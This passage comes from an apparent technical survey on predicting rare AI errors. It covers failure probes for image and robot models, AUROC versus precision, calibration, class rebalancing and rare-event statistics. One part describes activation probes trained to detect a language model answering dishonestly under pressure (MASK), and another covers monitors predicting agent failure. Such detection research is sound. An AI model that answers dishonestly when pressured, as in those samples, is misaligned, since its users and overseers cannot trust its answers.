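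Their final design, SuperMentor, is a transformer trained only on ImageNet images altered by weak adversarial attacks. The table below compares it with other methods, using ResNet50 as the base model. The middle columns show averages over four types of distortion and four types of attack.

| Method | Ordinary images | Distorted | Attacked | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperMentor | 73.3% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 70.4% |
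| Top probability, threshold 0.7 | 77.5% | 73.2% | 56.1% | 65.1% |
| Top probability, threshold 0.9 | 78.7% | 68.9% | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| ConfidNet | 67.8% | 61.5% | 56.4% | 59.3% |

SuperMentor's overall lead comes from the attacked images. On ordinary images, a fixed threshold on the base model's own top probability did better and needs no training. The overall figure averages 25 tests, counting each distortion and attack at three strengths. Only one test uses ordinary images, so that result has little effect on the average. On ordinary images of colorectal tissue, however, the mentor reached 88.5%, compared with 72.5% for the best of three thresholds on top probability.

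Even at the better accuracy figures, a mentor would be of limited use if errors were rare. Suppose a mentor were 73.3% accurate on both right and wrong answers, and the base model got 100 of 10,000 answers wrong. The mentor would flag about 73 of the errors along with about 2,640 right answers, for a precision of 2.7%.

Mentors also predicted the other base model's errors about as well as those of the model they had trained on. This suggests that much of what they learn is which images are hard for image classifiers in general.

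### Predicting a robot's failures before they happen

In robotics, a failure prediction has to come early enough for someone to act on it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. At each step, a probe combines a summary of the model's activations with summaries from earlier steps, and outputs a failure score and a probable type of failure. The probe adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond step.

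To train the probe, the researchers needed to know when each failed attempt went wrong. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the time and type of each failure from video, at about one cent per failed attempt. The probe learned only from the steps up to that time, because a robot that has already dropped a bowl looks different from one about to drop it. On the largest simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

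The table gives the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20%. SAFE-LSTM is an earlier probe that treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure. The distance method measures whether the activations are closer to those of past failures or past successes, without a neural network of its own.

| Test tasks | Failure rate in the dataset | New probe | SAFE-LSTM | Distance method |
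|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar tasks | 58% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 71.2% |
| Simulated, new tasks | 58% | 40.2% | 40.4% | 30.6% |
| Simulated, new combinations of known elements | 58% | 47.0% | 41.2% | 22.3% |
| Simulated, new skills | 58% | 39.0% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| Real robot, new task | 64% | 25.8% | 25.1% | 19.6% |

On familiar tasks, comparing activations with past examples worked about as well as the trained probe. The trained probe did better when the tasks changed, but every method then became much less accurate. On the real robot, the new probe's lead over SAFE-LSTM was too small to mean much, and it disappeared when Podolinsky and colleagues moved the marked failure times one second later.

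They also calibrated the alarm threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at or below α and the share of failures flagged in time at or above β. They used a binomial test to check whether each candidate threshold's results on 158 to 209 labelled attempts supported both limits with 90% confidence overall. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. With α = 20% and β = 35%, it found a threshold in 7 of 14 runs. On familiar tasks, all seven thresholds met both limits. On unfamiliar tasks, where the statistical guarantee does not apply, five met the false-alarm limit and four met the detection limit.

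The two limits also give a lower bound on precision. If a share π of attempts fail, then

precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

At the simulated benchmark's failure rate, α and β guarantee a precision of about 71%. If 1% of attempts failed, the same α and β would guarantee only 1.7%. Each calibration set contained 92 to 120 failures, and collecting that many at a 1% failure rate would take roughly 10,000 attempts.

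### Probes against simple rules

A probe that predicts failures may be detecting something simpler than a flaw in the base model's work, such as the length of the answer. Long answers are often wrong because hard questions need long answers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using hard mathematics problems and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3. The models answered wrongly in 20% and 17% of attempts respectively.

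One task was to find the step at which an attempt went irretrievably wrong. Subhnil and colleagues cut each failed attempt into steps and had the model continue from about every second step, usually eight times each. They defined the failing step as the first at which the chance of a right answer was 10% or less and stayed there for all later steps. The competing rule used only the attempt's length. For an attempt with L steps, it chose step f × (L − 1), rounded, with f fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, it would choose step 9 of a 13-step attempt. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the failing step.

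The table shows the results for the smaller model. The "value" probe learned from the success rates of the continuations, while the "final-answer" probe learned only from whether the finished attempt was right.

| Probe | Failed attempts tested | Probe correct | Length rule correct | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the failing step | 2,289, all new | 45–46% | 47% | 0 of 10 |
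| Value and final-answer | 205–242 per run, new to the value probe | 30–36% | 48% | 0 of 20 |
| Value and final-answer | 818, some used in training | 32–38% | 45% | 0 of 20 |

In the first row, the probe and the rule are nearly tied, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. In each run, they disagreed about roughly a third of the attempts, and each was correct in about half of those cases. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training variants. The activations therefore appear to contain some information about the failing step beyond length, but no single probe extracted enough of it to beat the rule.

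The data may be partly at fault. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a 10% chance, so many of the recorded failing steps are probably slightly off. In about half of the attempts, Subhnil and colleagues also mistakenly used activations from an earlier step for the final step.

The probe was better at predicting whether the final answer was wrong than at locating the failing step, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. However, a classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77, so most of the probe's success did not require access to activations. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other simple variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, still well above chance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's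 AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04.

These results show why we cannot tell from a good score what a probe has learned to detect. Activations encode a text's length and format and a question's difficulty, along with anything specific to the mistake. Training favours whatever predicts the error labels, and simple cues are often the easiest to learn. A probe that relies on them can still be useful, but it may fail where they no longer correlate with errors.

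Some error predictors do pass such tests. *FARM* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.857 across seven robot tasks for a failure detector built on a frozen world model's activations. The detector did better than classifiers given only summary statistics of those activations, such as their average size and rate of change. *StopLoss* (2026) trained language models as monitors to predict from an unfinished run whether an AI agent would fail at its task. Every trained group of monitors beat a score based only on the number of steps taken, which was close to chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). At the fifth step, when all runs were equally long and the step count could not help, the main group had an AUROC of about 0.64 in two test settings, compared with 0.49 and 0.45 for the same model before training.

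## What rare errors do to accuracy measures and probabilities

How many of the FARM detector's alarms will be false depends partly on how often the robot fails, so an operator cannot work it out from the detector's AUROC of 0.857 alone. In the running example, the base model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong. Suppose an error predictor has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, which is better than most of the predictors described so far. It flags 90 of the 100 errors and 495 of the 9,900 right answers. Its precision is 90 out of 585, or 15%, so a reviewer reads between six and seven flagged answers for each error found.

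To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the predictor could raise only 10 false alarms in 9,900 cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about fifty times lower.

### Precision depends on the error rate, AUROC does not

Let π be the error rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The flagged answers then contain errors and right answers in the ratio πr to (1 − π)f, so

precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × r/f.

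The ratio r/f describes the predictor, and here it is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The other factor is the odds that an answer is wrong before anyone consults the predictor. The same predictor gives very different precision as those odds change:

| Error rate | Precision at 90% recall and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

Recall counts only errors and the false-alarm rate counts only right answers, so adding more right answers of the same kind changes neither. The AUROC compares one error with one right answer at a time, and stays constant for the same reason. If the scores of errors and of right answers follow bell curves of equal width, this predictor has an AUROC of 0.98 in every row of the table. Reaching 90% precision at a 1% error rate would take an AUROC of about 0.999, so a difference that looks negligible on this scale can matter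 a great deal. (The AUROC can still change if the kind of error changes, for instance if developers improve a base model and only its subtler mistakes remain.)

Clinical risk models show the same pattern, with a disease in place of an error. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained such models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. In three of the datasets, the outcome to predict is diabetes itself:

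| Outcome | Event rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Andersen and colleagues report a precision-recall area of 0.97 but an AUROC of only 0.70 for sepsis patients, 7.4% of whom died. They probably counted survival as the positive class, in which case random scores would give a precision-recall area of 0.93.

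The AUROC is the better measure for comparing predictors across datasets with different error rates, or on a test set to which someone has added extra errors. Precision is the better measure for deciding whether to use a predictor at all. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, make that decision explicit with a quantity called net benefit:

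net benefit = (errors flagged − t/(1 − t) × right answers flagged) / N.

Here t is the lowest chance of error at which a review is worthwhile, and net benefit is positive exactly when precision exceeds t. Setting t at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each error found. The predictor above then has a net benefit of (90 − 495/9)/10,000 = 0.0035, compared with zero for flagging nothing. At t = 20%, which allows at most four false alarms per error, its net benefit is −0.0034, and the owner would do better without it.

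The AUROC is also limited because it averages over every possible false-alarm rate. An owner with time to review 300 of the 10,000 answers will never use a rate above about 3%, so most of the average covers thresholds the owner won't use. This mattered when Andersen and colleagues predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where 1.85% of measurements were low. When they discarded most of the normal measurements before training, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

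### Calibration that identifies nothing

In the running example, one predictor gives every answer a 1% chance of error. A second gives 200 answers a 30% chance, of which 60 are wrong, and the other 9,800 a 0.41% chance, of which 40 are wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero, but a reviewer can use only the second to decide which answers to check first.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a right answer), does separate the two forecasts. It is 0.0099 for the constant forecast and 0.0082 for the informative one. Both scores look excellent because errors are rare. Even a predictor that assigns every answer a zero chance of error scores 0.0100, with a calibration error of only one percentage point. At a 1% error rate, a Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared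 with the constant forecast's score. The informative forecast's score is 17% better than that baseline.

Expected calibration error also weights each group of answers by its size, so a large error in a small group barely changes the total. Suppose a predictor gives 50 answers an 80% chance of error and the remaining 9,950 a 0.9% chance. If 10 of the 50 are wrong, the actual error rate in that group is 20%, and the forecast is off by 60 percentage points. But the group holds only 0.5% of the answers, so it adds just 0.3 points to the calibration error. The other group adds almost nothing, since 90 errors in 9,950 answers is very close to 0.9%. The total of about 0.3 points looks very good, but someone relying on the forecasts would expect 40 errors among the 50 answers and find 10.

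Dividing answers into ten equal-sized groups, as Kadavath and colleagues did, makes the fault harder to see. The 50 answers are then in the top group with 950 low-risk ones, so the largest visible gap shrinks from 60 points to about 3. Reporting calibration separately for the outputs someone would act on fixes this, although the observed frequency in so small a group is itself uncertain. All these measures also assume the error labels are correct, and at a 1% error rate a small share of mistaken labels can change them substantially.

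### Predictors that learn never to warn

Training can go wrong in a similar way. The predictor with 90% recall misses 10 errors and raises 495 false alarms, so it misclassifies 505 answers and has an accuracy of about 95%. A predictor that never flags anything misclassifies only 100, so its accuracy is 99% even though it catches no errors.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes never predicts failure. A robot observes a number o but not a disturbance ε. Each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if o + ε is at least c. Given o, the chance of failure is (1 + o − c)/2 wherever that lies between 0 and 1. This chance exceeds one half only if o exceeds c, so the best predictor predicts failure only when o is above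 c.

At c = 1, no observation is above c, so the rule predicts success every time, although the robot fails 12.5% of the time. More training data would not help, because this rule already minimises the number of mistakes. The observation is still informative. The chance of failure is zero when o is negative, 25% when o is 0.5, and almost 50% when o is close to 1, and ranking situations by o alone gives an AUROC of 0.88. The success rate at which warnings stop, 87.5%, is specific to this example. In general, a predictor trained this way gives no warnings when no observation raises the chance of an error above one half.

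The remedy is to weight the two kinds of mistake separately. Plain misclassification equals

π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate,

where the miss rate is one minus recall. At a 1% error rate, the false-alarm rate gets 99 times the weight of the miss rate. Farid and colleagues replace these weights with ones the developer chooses:

(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate.

With λ = 1/2 and c = 1, the best rule predicts failure whenever o exceeds 0.25. It catches 94% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 29%.

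At a 1% error rate, however, equal weights (λ = 1/2) count one missed error as much as 99 false alarms. An owner who would accept at most nine false alarms to catch one error should set λ to 11/12. Alternatively, the owner could use a calibrated predictor and flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of error, which gives the same decisions.

Farid and colleagues also prove limits on how badly a trained predictor can do in new environments of the same kind. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution over network weights. For plain misclassification with N training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

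true error ≤ training error + R, where R = √((D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

D measures how far training has moved the distribution from one fixed beforehand. For the weighted error, the margin R becomes

(5/3) × √((1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)) + (λ/p₀ + (1 − λ)/p₁) × R.

Here p₀ and p₁ are cautious estimates of the shares of successes and failures, and p is the smaller of the two. Setting λ to 0 bounds the miss rate alone, and setting it to 1 bounds the false-alarm rate.

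This margin depends strongly on how rare failures are. With 10,000 environments, 95% confidence, λ = 1/2, and the favourable assumptions that D is zero and the shares are known exactly, the margin is 0.13 if 20% of attempts fail and 1.35 if 1% fail. A margin of 1.35 guarantees nothing, because the weighted error cannot exceed 1. Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of examples of the rarer outcome is enough for a bound at a given confidence level. That fits the first term of the margin, which depends on Np, but the second term grows roughly as 1/(p√N), so the number of failures needed rises as failures become rarer.

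Farid and colleagues' experiments involved common failures. A simulated drone crashed in 25.3% of environments, and its failure predictor was wrong in 10.1%, against a guaranteed maximum of 12.8%. A simulated robot arm failed in 12.4% of grasps, and its predictor was wrong in 5.8%, against a guaranteed maximum of 8.7%. Both maximums are lower than the error rate from never predicting failure, which equals the failure rate. They leave meaningful guarantees for a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time to future work.

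### Balancing the training data and correcting for it

Developers often deal with rare errors by resampling or reweighting the training data. Undersampling discards some of the correct answers, and oversampling duplicates errors. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates artificial errors by interpolating between real ones. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged but counts each error more heavily, as ContactGuard's probe does.

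Undersampling puts errors in more of the small batches that a neural network learns from. At a 1% error rate, a random batch of 64 examples contains no errors 53% of the time. Undersampling also saves money when each example is expensive to collect or process. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) studied 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a random sample of the peaceful pairs, usually no more than two to five times as many. In the running example, this means keeping all 100 errors and 200 to 500 right answers.

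Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, prove that keeping only a sample of the common class does not make the estimates more variable in the limit of large data, provided the examples kept still far outnumber the rare ones. Cutting the common class to about the size of the rare class does increase the variability.

Undersampling distorts the probabilities, but in a predictable way. If a developer keeps every error and a random share s of the right answers, the odds of an error become 1/s times as high for every kind of input. To undo this, one adds the logarithm of s to the predicted log-odds:

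corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds + ln s.

Suppose s is 1%, so that the training set contains 100 errors and 99 right answers. A forecast of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of zero. Adding ln 0.01, which is −4.6, gives odds of 1 to 100 and a corrected forecast of 0.99%. Other forecasts change as follows:

| Forecast after balanced training | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% |
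| 50% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 49.7% |

An answer that looks almost certain to be wrong in the balanced data is therefore about as likely to be right as wrong in use. The correction shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking.

King and Zeng give the correction for logistic regression, and Wang and colleagues extend it to neural networks. The correction requires the developer to choose at random which right answers to keep. If the developer favors some kinds of right answer, the single share s no longer works, and Wang and colleagues replace it with each input's own chance of selection. King and Zeng also describe weighting the sampled examples during training instead, so that each class counts as much as it does in the full population. This is somewhat less efficient, but more robust if the model has the wrong form.

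The formula can fail even with random selection. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, applied it to random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, to predict wildfires in part of Alberta. Only 0.06% of the training observations contained a fire. The predicted total should not depend on how many fire-free observations they kept or on a technical setting of the random forest, but across the combinations they tried, the largest total was more than 40% above the smallest.

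This is partly because the correction greatly magnifies small differences among high forecasts. In a simulation with s = 3%, the highest forecasts of two forests were 0.984 and 0.952 before correction, and 0.649 and 0.373 after. Phelps and colleagues recommend methods that learn the correction from data instead, such as beta calibration, which fits a flexible curve from forecasts to outcomes.

### Evidence on balancing from clinical models

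Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the effect of uncorrected balancing by fitting logistic regressions with and without balancing in 24 simulated settings, each with 2,000 training sets. They measured bias by the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. At a 1% event rate, the median intercept was −4.5 or lower for every balancing method, and close to zero without balancing. This is close to the log-odds formula's value of ln(1/99), or −4.6, since balancing a 1% event rate multiplies the odds by 99.

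Balancing the classes never raised the median AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, and undersampling often lowered it. With 2,500 cases and a 1% event rate, undersampling leaves only about 25 events and 25 non-events to learn from.

When van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained models at a 1% event rate without balancing the data, the models typically caught no events at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold fixed this just as well as balancing did. They found the same with real data on ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. Ordinary logistic regression caught 31% of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 50%, and either balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 19.2% raised this to around 70%. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (2013) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, showing that under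 mild conditions both approaches converge on the best achievable average of recall and the share of non-events left unflagged.

Andersen and colleagues extended the comparison to real datasets and more complex models. Balancing lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. For one model of undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUROC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The study tested only full balancing, and milder ratios may do less damage.

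Some evidence favors resampling. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling appeared to improve ranking for some algorithms, though the resulting models often predicted too many events. Balancing could be worthwhile in such cases if the developer then recalibrated the probabilities. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* (2026), a study of stroke patients, recalibration lowered the Brier score of a logistic regression with SMOTE from 0.180 to 0.123, close to the 0.122 obtained without SMOTE. But in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that recalibration did not always undo the damage from balancing.

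Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, report the opposite bias, that models trained on unbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability of the rare class. How large this bias appears depends heavily on how it is measured. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise a 2014 paper by the same two researchers for judging forecasts by a Brier score computed on the rare class alone. That score improves whenever forecasts rise, whether or not they become more accurate, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor's forecasts look too low. For example, the informative predictor described earlier, which forecasts either 30% or 0.41%, gives the 100 actual errors an average probability of only 18%.

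King and Zeng identify a real underestimate, but it is a matter of small samples. In a simple logistic regression where only the constant term is unknown, they approximate its bias as

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π)),

where n is the number of labelled examples. With 10,000 examples and a 1% error rate, the bias is −0.005, which turns a true 1% into 0.995%. With 200 examples it is −0.25, which turns 1% into 0.78%. Both effects are tiny beside the 99-fold change in the odds that comes from balancing. As Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, puts it, the difficulty lies in having few events, not in their being a small share of the data: 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, and 2,000 in 100,000 are not.

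## How much a handful of labelled errors can teach

Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when events are rare, the precision of a fitted logistic regression depends on the number of events, not on the size of the dataset. This matches Allison's point that the difficulty comes from having few events rather than from their small share of the data. An error predictor therefore learns about as much from 10,000 labelled answers with 100 errors as from a million with 100 errors.

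### Why the number of errors sets the limit

Suppose the log-odds of an error are α + βx, where x is some feature of the answer, such as its length. A labelled answer with probability p of being wrong adds information about β in proportion to p(1 − p). When p is small, this is almost equal to p, so the sum of p(1 − p) over all the answers is close to the expected number of errors. At a 1% error rate, 10,000 answers contribute 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 units. A million answers at a 0.01% error rate contribute about 100 units, as do 400 answers at a 50% error rate.

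In Wang's theorem, errors become rarer as the dataset grows, but their total number n₁ still increases. The estimate of β then has a variance proportional to 1/n₁, and the number of answers drops out of the formula. For a single feature, the formula gives the slope a standard error of

1 / (s√n₁),

where s is the standard deviation of the feature among the errors. Wang checked the theorem in simulations with a true slope of 1 and s equal to 1:

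| Observations | Event rate | Average number of events | Standard error from the formula | Typical error in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 40 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016% | 160 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

The last dataset is a thousand times larger than the first but has only eight times as many events, and its typical error is a third as large. If precision depended on the number of observations, the error would have fallen by a factor of about 32.

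A slope of 1 means raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of an error by 2.7. With 100 errors, the 95% interval for that multiplier runs from about 2.2 to 3.3. With 10 errors, it runs from about 1.5 to 5, so 10 errors are enough to show that the feature matters but not how much.

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many errors. An owner who has found 100 errors by labelling 10,000 answers at a 1% error rate would need 40,000 labels in total to find 400. Improving the base model makes this harder, because at an error rate of 0.1%, finding even 100 errors takes 100,000 labels.

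Wang and colleagues extended the theorem from logistic regression to a broad class of models that includes neural networks. They assume that the model has the right form, although in one simulation where it did not, the variance still fell at least as fast as the number of events rose. They also assume that an event stays rare whatever the features are. Car crashes fit this assumption because most drivers who make phone calls do not crash, even though calls make crashes more likely. The theorem would not apply to COVID-19 infection if it were rare in a population but common among people who lived with an infected relative.

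Errors can violate the second assumption too. If a base model fails on nearly every question in Basque, and Basque questions are rare, ten labelled errors may be enough to expose the problem. The theorem describes the harder case, where many features each raise the risk of error a little.

It also covers only models with few parameters compared with the number of errors. A common rule of thumb in regression is to use at most one predictor for every ten events, so 100 errors would support about ten predictors. A linear probe may have thousands of weights, one for each activation. It can learn from 100 errors only if something restricts those weights, such as the penalty on large weights in ContactGuard's probe.

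### Which answers to keep

Because errors supply most of the information, a developer can discard most of the right answers. The resulting increase in variance depends on how many remain for each error. When the features have only a weak effect, Wang's formulas imply that keeping k right answers per error multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/k, compared with having unlimited right answers.

| Right answers kept per error | Variance multiplied by | 100 errors are worth |
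|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 67 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 83 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 99 (all of them at a 1% error rate) | 1.01 | 99 |

Full balancing thus wastes half of the errors' value, while going from 10 right answers per error to 99 adds only the last few percent. The loss can be greater when a feature has a strong effect. In another of Wang's simulations, with about 400 events in 100,000 observations, cutting the non-events to roughly the number of events lost much of the precision. Keeping more than a tenth of the non-events (a tenth is about 25 per event) gave almost the same precision as keeping them all. In both cases, the estimates included a correction for the discarded data, such as the log-odds correction described earlier.

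The choice of right answers matters most when few are kept for training. Wang and colleagues show that the best sample favours right answers that a preliminary model rates as likely errors, because these help most in separating right answers from errors. They tested this on records of whether users clicked on advertisements, with about 80 non-clicks for every click. A neural network trained on such a sample ranked new cases better than one trained on a purely random sample.

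Duplicating errors adds no information, and doing so at random can lose some. Wang analysed a scheme that uses each error once and then adds a random number of copies, λ on average, with weights that correct for the duplication. The variance is multiplied by

1 + λ/(1 + λ)²,

which is largest at λ = 1, where it equals 1.25. At that setting, 100 errors are worth only 80, because chance gives some of them several times the influence of others. With nine extra copies on average, the factor falls to 1.09. Giving every error the same weight avoids the loss, but still leaves the developer with 100 errors.

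### What clean checks can certify

An owner who only wants to know that errors are rare, not to predict them, can learn this from right answers. If the true error rate is π, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

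After 300 checks with no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks with no errors. A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of checks, so showing that the rate is below 1% would then take about 475 checks.

An error predictor would learn almost nothing from these clean checks, because they include no errors. They are also weak evidence about the kinds of question the model gets wrong most often. If 1% of questions are about drug doses, and the model gets half of those wrong but makes no other errors, its overall error rate is 0.5% and it has about a 22% chance of passing all 300 random checks.

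The same arithmetic limits how precisely a test can measure an error predictor's recall. If the predictor flags all ten errors in a test set, its true recall could still be as low as 74%, because a predictor with that recall would flag all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 3/n shortcut gives 70%, which is too rough at n = 10. Having thousands of right answers in the same test set would give a precise false-alarm rate but would not narrow the range for recall.

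An upper limit on an error rate is also a poor estimate of that rate. Suppose an old model is known to be wrong 5% of the time and a new one has passed 30 checks without an error. The upper limit for the new model is about 10%, so an owner who treated the limit as the error rate would keep the old one. But a model with a 5% error rate would pass all 30 checks only 21% of the time, so the evidence favours the new model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations for caution may backfire. It recommends starting from an explicit prior belief about the error rate and using the whole updated distribution.

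The choice of prior then matters. After 300 clean checks, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1 in 302. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to express ignorance, gives 1 in 602. Forecasting failures that have never occurred requires further assumptions, which the next section examines.

### Probes trained on one to ten examples

The theory above concerns large samples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested very small ones. They trained some probes to detect spam from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9b as it read emails, and others to detect when Llama-3.3-70B was answering dishonestly. Their positive examples were therefore spam emails and dishonest answers, not wrong answers. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that first asks a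 model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then pressures it to contradict that belief.

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets with sets containing the same positives but far more negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They tried 13 kinds of probe, including linear ones, and repeated each experiment with ten random splits of the data. The table shows the average advantage of the unbalanced sets for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

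| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives clearly improved the AUROC when positives were scarcest, but made little difference once there were 50 or more positives. The recall gain for dishonest answers, however, was about the same in both ranges. In the last two rows, which test transfer using probes trained on emails, the extra negatives lowered recall, perhaps because the probes learned more from them about ordinary emails than about spam.

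This benefit from extra negatives may seem to conflict with the advice to discard most right answers, but the factor 1 + 1/k accounts for both. With five positives and five negatives, the variance is proportional to 2/5, or 0.4. Adding 1,745 negatives lowers it to 0.2. With 100 positives, the same 1,750 negatives lower it from 0.02 to about 0.011. Both reductions are close to half, but the first is some twenty times larger in absolute terms, so it has more effect on the ranking. In the first case, 50 negatives would have been enough to bring the variance down to 0.22. A developer with five errors should therefore use many more than five right answers, but may not need thousands. (With so few positives and so many activations, the formula is only a rough guide.)

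Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write more spam from between one and ten real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling was best. Performance usually fell at 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to learn the generator's style, and when they read the synthetic emails, they found that some were very similar. Probes that compare an email with the average positive example got much worse with many synthetic examples, while those based on sparse features (patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations) continued to improve. On text messages, three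 to five times the original number tended to help.

Synthetic data can work on a larger scale when a developer can describe the target in words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes entirely on conversations that GPT-4o had written to be high-stakes or low-stakes. On other datasets, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used, half of them high-stakes, improved its AUROC. The synthetic data still helped with 256 such examples.

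A base model's own errors are harder to synthesise. A generator can produce a positive example of spam by writing a typical spam email. But if it writes a question similar to one the base model failed, someone still has to run the base model on the new question and grade its answer to find out whether it is wrong.

Two other features of the data make the results hard to apply directly to error prediction. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma could already classify correctly and MASK questions on which Llama had shown that it knew the right answer. This was meant to make the probes detect spam or dishonesty rather than factual mistakes, but it removed the cases that an error predictor has to find. Their test sets were also half positive, so the same probes would have much lower precision at a 1% error rate.

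A developer with three labelled errors also could not have known which five of the 13 probes would turn out best. Tyagi and Heimersheim did, however, fix the probes' settings in advance for their main results, because setting aside positives to tune them would have been unrealistic. They also found that probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, although some smaller models did better than larger ones. An alternative to training a probe, covered in a later section, is to show a language model its own past failures in the prompt.

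### Choosing which answers to label

At a 1% error rate, random labelling finds one error per 100 labels. If errors resemble one another, a developer can find more with the same number of labels by labelling answers similar to known errors. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) developed such a search for image classifiers. The search uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar values.

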